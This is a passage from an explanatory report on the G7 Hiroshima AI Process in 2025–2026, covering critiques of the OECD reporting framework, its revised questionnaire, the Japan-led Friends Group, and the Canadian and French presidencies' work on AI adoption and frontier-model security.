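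Kang's report has a different problem, because anyone counting "yes" answers would have recorded a planned procedure as something his organisation already did. He answered "yes" when the OECD asked whether the organisation documents its response to incidents, since his rules include a procedure for doing so. But it had nothing in use, so it could have had no incidents to document.

### Objections from users, and the replies

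The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of two Washington organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The researchers reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked at AI companies and civil society groups. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all submitted reports, give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. The study is nonetheless quite critical of how large developers report.

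Bogen and colleagues found most answers general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other measurements, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave the least detail and pointed to their own websites instead. Bogen and colleagues' table of submissions lists 10 pages for Anthropic's report, 14 for Fayston's and 60 for Microsoft's. Length is a poor measure of quality, but a company can later change a linked page, leaving readers without a record of what it originally reported.

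The researchers recommended that organisations state which parts of a report someone independent had checked, when and with what result, but they did not call for compulsory audits. Supporters of the scheme see the lack of audits as an advantage. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) argue in *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* that this opens reporting to small companies, and that readers should value honesty about unfinished work over perfection.

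That argument is fair for a small company but weak for a developer with thousands of staff. The handbook also shows that a report may contain little new information. In it, Koichi Takagi of the Japanese telecommunications company KDDI explains that his team had a generative AI model draft its answers from public sources "within seconds". Employees then checked the drafts, and executives approved the report.

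Another complaint was that the reports were hard to compare. Of the 24 organisations, 13 described company-wide policies, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, meaning organisations that use AI systems. A business choosing between two suppliers could easily find that their reports covered different things.

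Participants had doubts about this too, but they did not want to be graded. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants and presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency* describes strong objections from several people there, who feared that rankings would discourage participation and reward companies for looking good. The researchers accepted the objections and suggested treating a report as recognition of effort. But without any comparison, a careful company gains little over a careless one, and Bogen and colleagues warn that this may weaken the motive to report well.

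Few people know about the scheme. About half of the respondents to the American survey had heard of it but knew no details. Actual awareness is probably lower, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, where people interested in AI policy were more likely to see the survey. The Tokyo interviewees said the framework was poorly understood even inside their own organisations. The Tokyo researchers proposed creating a logo for participants, holding an annual summit and approaching institutional investors.

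The incentives to report are also weak. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had served on the task force advising on the questionnaire submitted a report, even though they knew the scheme well. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers should count a good report in a company's favour when they award contracts or funding.

Some participants already see a benefit. Muneki Nemoto of the telecommunications company NTT, which helped design the framework, writes in the handbook that the work brought media attention and strengthened cohesion across the group's international projects. Salesforce, an American software company, makes a commercial case for the framework in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. Both companies chose to take part, so their experience is little evidence of what would persuade Meta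 or xAI.

### Version 2.0

The OECD addressed some of these complaints in the revised questionnaire of May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. It kept the seven sections but changed some questions and combined tick-box answers with written explanations in several of them. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The OECD also added links to its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and questions on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

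The main aim was to bring in more organisations, especially small and medium-sized companies. Participants in the first round had asked for a simpler form and separate tracks for different roles. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said at the launch that the "streamlined approach" would help smaller companies in particular.

The new format has already made comparison easier. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, by Lucia Russo and Eunseo Dana Choi (1 December 2026), counts answers that analysts of the first round would have had to piece together from free text. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 described assessing an agent's whole setup, including the tools it can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. This finding is useful because an agent built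 on a harmless model can still do damage if it has access to the wrong system, and because it gives the other 18 organisations a concrete practice to copy.

Version 2.0 did less to make the reports easier to verify. Ticked boxes are as hard to check as written answers, and because they are easier to count, it matters more to separate plans like Kang's from working practices. The OECD will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis, four and a half months after the original deadline of 1 September 2026.

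## How the Friends Group and the Canadian and French presidencies carried the process on

While Italy and the OECD built the reporting framework, Japan used the Friends Group to win support from more countries, another task in the December 2023 work plan. The group grew to 70 members by August 2026. During their G7 presidencies, Canada and France kept the process in their ministers' declarations. Canada drew on it to help small firms adopt AI, and France made it a starting point for talks on the security of frontier models, the most capable systems.

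### What joining the Friends Group involves

Kishida launched the group with 49 countries and regions on 2 May 2024, at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in Paris, which Japan chaired. He promised to take the lead in making global rules for generative AI through the group, according to the news site Nordot (2024).

Members of the Friends Group have few obligations. The *Supporters* page (2025) of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. Members meet online or in person to exchange information about AI policy, and they consult companies and academics. They do not have to write the code into law or get their companies to report, and the G7 still controls the texts.

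The United States is a good example of how little membership constrains a government. It appears in the members' list in MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (October 2025). In September 2025, G20 ministers met in South Africa to discuss the digital economy and AI. The United States and others objected to a joint declaration, so the hosts issued chair's statements instead, according to slides Iida presented that November.

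Iida himself chairs the Friends Group, and by November 2025 he was also an adviser to MIC.

With so little to sign up to, the group grew quickly, as did the Partners' Community of companies and other organisations that support it.

| Date | Friends Group (including the EU) | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
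| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 (group), October 2026 (partners) | 70 | 52 |

Every OECD and EU country had joined the Friends Group by November 2025, so the 11 members that joined later, including Peru, all came from outside both organisations. That is real progress towards Japan's aim of reaching developing countries. But China, Brazil and South Africa were not on the November list. Brazil, whose diplomat had asked Japan in Kyoto for a more inclusive dialogue, attended the group's March 2026 meeting only as an observer.

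### The Tokyo meetings and the Partners' Community

Representatives of about 40 countries came to the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. They described their own AI policies and discussed risks and governance. At the meeting, MIC launched the Partners' Community with 16 founding organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the World Bank and the European non-profit SaferAI. According to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, the partners were to help member governments understand and apply the process, and to bring more companies into the reporting framework. MIC told its advisory panel on AI governance in December 2025 that partners take on no financial or other obligations.

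The second meeting, on 15 and 16 March 2026, was more ambitious. The OECD and the World Bank co-hosted it, nine countries took part at ministerial level, and 190 people attended, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). There, the OECD announced the trial of its revised questionnaire, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy for developing countries. Yet only 34 of the 66 members came, fewer than the year before, when the group was smaller, so many governments seem willing to join the group without sending anyone to Tokyo.

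### The Action Plan 2026

At the end of the March meeting Mukoyama Jun, a parliamentary vice-minister at MIC, announced a programme for the coming year. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) published it as *Action Plan 2026*, with the organisations that lead each item:

- **Workshops** on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework, led by the OECD, MIC and Thailand's foreign ministry.
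- **Seminars and shared information** on AI governance, led by MIC, Egypt's communications ministry, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and a number of companies and non-profits.
- **A study of interoperability** between the process and other sets of rules, led by MIC, IMDA and Fayston Preparatory School.
- **Examples of AI in use**, which the UN Development Programme, OpenAI, Google and others will publish, mostly on their websites.
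- **Training**, including the World Bank's AI Academy, which it runs with MIC, and programmes for students.

IMDA and MIC are comparing the Code of Conduct with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries. This is probably the most useful project, and it is the practical work on interoperability that the G7 left undone in 2023. Unlike the code, the ASEAN guide includes recommendations to governments, but according to Iida's slides the main contents are equivalent. A company in Bangkok that already follows the guide could use a clause-by-clause comparison to see what else the code requires.

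SaferAI planned a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, and Thailand's foreign ministry planned to test a draft OECD policy toolkit with officials from the region. Unlike these two plans, many of the companies' entries have no clear product or date. Autodesk, a maker of design software, lists what it has done "to date", and Salesforce describes its free online courses. Anthropic wrote that it reports on its safety policy through the reporting framework, although two months later it was not on the OECD's list of pledges for version 2.0.

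The plan has no budget and no targets for the group as a whole. Ministries or agencies from only four countries (Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore) lead any of the items, and Japan is the only G7 member among them. The other G7 governments have joined the Friends Group, but Japan does most of the work.

### Japan's support through three prime ministers

Japan changed prime minister twice after Kishida launched the group, and both successors backed it. Ishiba Shigeru sent a video message to the February 2025 meeting. Takaichi was prime minister by the second meeting, where Horiuchi Noriko, MIC's state minister, read out a message from Takaichi. Hayashi Yoshimasa headed MIC at the time, and Fujii Hisayuki had replaced him by October.

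Japan's officials changed less than its politicians. Imagawa Takuo, MIC's vice-minister for policy coordination, attended both Tokyo meetings and accompanied Ishiba to the G7 summit in between. A special negotiator named Teramura promoted the group at an OECD meeting in November 2025, where members re-elected him vice-chair of the OECD's working group on AI governance. The process also suited Japan's preference for voluntary rules, so a new government had little reason to drop it.

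### Canada turns to adoption

Japan asked Canada to continue the process during Canada's 2025 presidency. Japan's own priorities were to increase use of the reporting framework and bring more countries into the Friends Group. It partly achieved these aims.

The G7 leaders met in Kananaskis, Alberta, from 15 to 17 June 2025. They replaced the usual long communiqué with short statements on separate subjects, including one on "AI for Prosperity". It covered the use of AI in government, its adoption by small and medium-sized firms, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. According to MIC's summary, the statement mentions the Hiroshima process twice. The leaders wanted to use the results of the process to develop tools that strengthen trust between businesses and consumers, and they listed the Friends Group among several initiatives for working with developing countries.

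The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks G7 promises, counted 47 commitments in the statement, more than a third of the summit's total. Only eight recognised any risk from AI. The team describes this as a deliberate move away from the emphasis on risk at the G7's 2018 summit in Charlevoix. MIC officials thought attention had also moved from safety to opportunity at the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025.

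Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, and Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation, led the ministers' meeting in Montreal on 8 and 9 December, according to Digital Watch's *G7 ministers meet in Montreal to boost industrial cooperation*. Horiuchi spoke there about the importance of promoting the process, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2025). In their declaration, which MIC translated into Japanese, the ministers credited the reporting framework with strengthening accountability. They also encouraged the OECD to attract more participants by helping readers understand the published reports, but they did not mention the Friends Group.

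Their main use of the process was a toolkit for small firms that adopt AI. The Canadian government wrote it for companies that buy and use AI systems, whereas the Code of Conduct addresses the developers. MIC's guide for participants explains how the toolkit adapts the code. The Canadian officials picked out three actions that small firms find especially hard to apply:

- **Action 1 (assessing risks):** before introducing a system, a firm should consider what each of its functions could do to the business.
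- **Action 2 (monitoring after release):** a firm using a high-risk system should watch for errors and misuse, and respond quickly with the others involved.
- **Action 10 (technical standards):** a firm can reduce its risks by choosing suppliers whose products meet AI standards.

The toolkit then points to free resources, such as the OECD's database of AI incidents, Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* and the reporting framework.

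This is a sensible adaptation. A firm of 20 accountants cannot red-team a language model, but it can work out what might go wrong before the system handles clients' tax returns, and it can ask the supplier about testing. If enough customers asked, developers would have a commercial reason to publish better reports. However, the toolkit does nothing about the risks at the top of the code's list, since a small customer cannot check whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

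### France returns to security

France made secure AI the first of four priorities for its ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework. Anne Le Hénanff was France's minister delegate for AI and digital technology. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), the ministers wrote more about the process than their predecessors had in Montreal. They commended the revised framework, supported efforts to attract more participants, and welcomed the Friends Group's Action Plan and its growth in developing countries.

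The ministers gave their strongest praise to the reporting framework, which they recognised as "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for making risk assessment and reporting more coherent. MIC's summary, *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), says they gave that recognition to the process as a whole, a small difference that makes Japan look better.

The ministers also agreed to start discussions on comparing methods of assessing AI risk. They wanted the discussions to involve the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which specialises in testing. The network could learn from companies' reports which methods are in use, but not whether those methods work.

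By the time the leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, access to advanced AI models had become a more urgent problem. On the Saturday before the summit, Anthropic had announced that it was closing access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said the US government had required it, on security grounds, to keep foreigners from using them, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to such models. They also assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, as iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

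Heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders for a working session on the last day, which the G7 Research Group describes as a first for the G7. The Code of Conduct was of little help with the main dispute, because it covers how developers should prevent harm and theft but not what should happen when one member government stops the others from using a model.

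### The October meeting on frontier models

Public alarm about AI grew over the summer, and in September Canada proposed a "technology stability board". Solomon told reporters on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts that day about the board, which would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a week earlier that it could resemble the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators.

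On 20 October, France's minister for AI and digital technology, the post Le Hénanff had held in May, chaired an online meeting of the G7 ministers on AI security and the protection of young people online. France issued a chair's statement on AI security, which Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) described in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, using MIC's translation. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a discussion, so it commits the other members to less than the joint declaration of May did.

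It covers two kinds of danger from frontier models. The first comes from the models themselves, and includes cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second comes from malicious people, who might use a model for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Loss of control was a new concern, as the ministers had not mentioned it in May and the nearest item in the 2023 code was about models that copy themselves or train other models.

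The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. They also saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The 2023 code did not define "incident", so they still have to agree on a definition.

According to the statement, the ministers built on the Hiroshima AI Process and their May declaration as they looked for ways to cooperate more closely. They preferred to use existing work, such as the reporting framework, the international testing network, the bodies that write technical standards, and the OECD's working group on AI governance.

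One option was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the parts of the G7 that deal with frontier models, particularly when something serious happens fast. At present four groups share the subject:

| Group | Who takes part, or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and Tech Working Group | the digital ministers' officials |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | national cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors |
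| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | part of the foreign ministers' work under France |

The members have considered creating the new group but have not decided to do so. Without it, all four might start work separately if a model found a way into banks' payment systems.

Fujii attended for Japan. He described the process as a common foundation for governing AI internationally and wanted it to respond quickly to new risks and technical advances. He offered to work with the other G7 members and the OECD on assessing risks and sharing information, to spread the G7's values through the Friends Group, and to develop trustworthy AI with like-minded and developing countries. The offer to work on risks and information fits the meeting's subject best. The offer to spread the G7's values suggests that Japan sees the Friends Group mainly as a way to bring G7 ideas to other countries, and less as a place where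 those countries can change them.

### A settled base, or a line in declarations?

Akinai thinks the October statement was a good result for Japan. A new international body would have started another contest over who designs and leads it, but the G7 relied on existing work, which let Japan bring in the framework it already had. Later events also support this view, since Italy, Canada and France all kept the process despite their different priorities, and President Trump's government joined the other members in approving texts that mention it favourably.

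However, a government risks almost nothing by repeating a friendly sentence from last year's declaration, while deleting it may offend Japan. The new tasks that members assigned are more revealing. In June the leaders gave work to finance and cybersecurity officials. In September Canada wanted a board that could evaluate models, and in October the ministers considered a high-level group. Akinai points out that Japan would need several ministries to take part in such a group. MIC could then be only one of several ministries with a say.

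The process seems settled as the G7's way of getting companies to describe their safety work, and as Japan's way of involving other governments. It has much less influence on the decisions that worried leaders in 2026: which models are safe to release, who may use them, and what to do in an emergency. To make those decisions, the members need test results and people with authority to act, and the process provides neither.

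Events after the October meeting support the same conclusion. Japanese and French officials discussed AI security in Tokyo on 5 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). Four days later, Takaichi joined a French-hosted meeting online, where she warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. Jiji Press's short report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), does not mention the Hiroshima process, though she may have referred to it.

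The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, and its plans for the process are unclear. The best clue is a 2025 memorandum on technology between the United States and Japan, parts of which Iida included in his slides. In it, the two governments promised to speed up the adoption of AI, promote exports of their AI technology and improve understanding of each other's guidelines so that companies' practices can converge. The last promise resembles the interoperability that Iida sought in 2023, but the passage does not mention the process.

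As chair, the United States could drop the subject by leaving it off the agenda. Japan could still convene the Friends Group, and the OECD could keep collecting reports, but the G7 would probably not revise the code, which it has left unchanged since October 2023.
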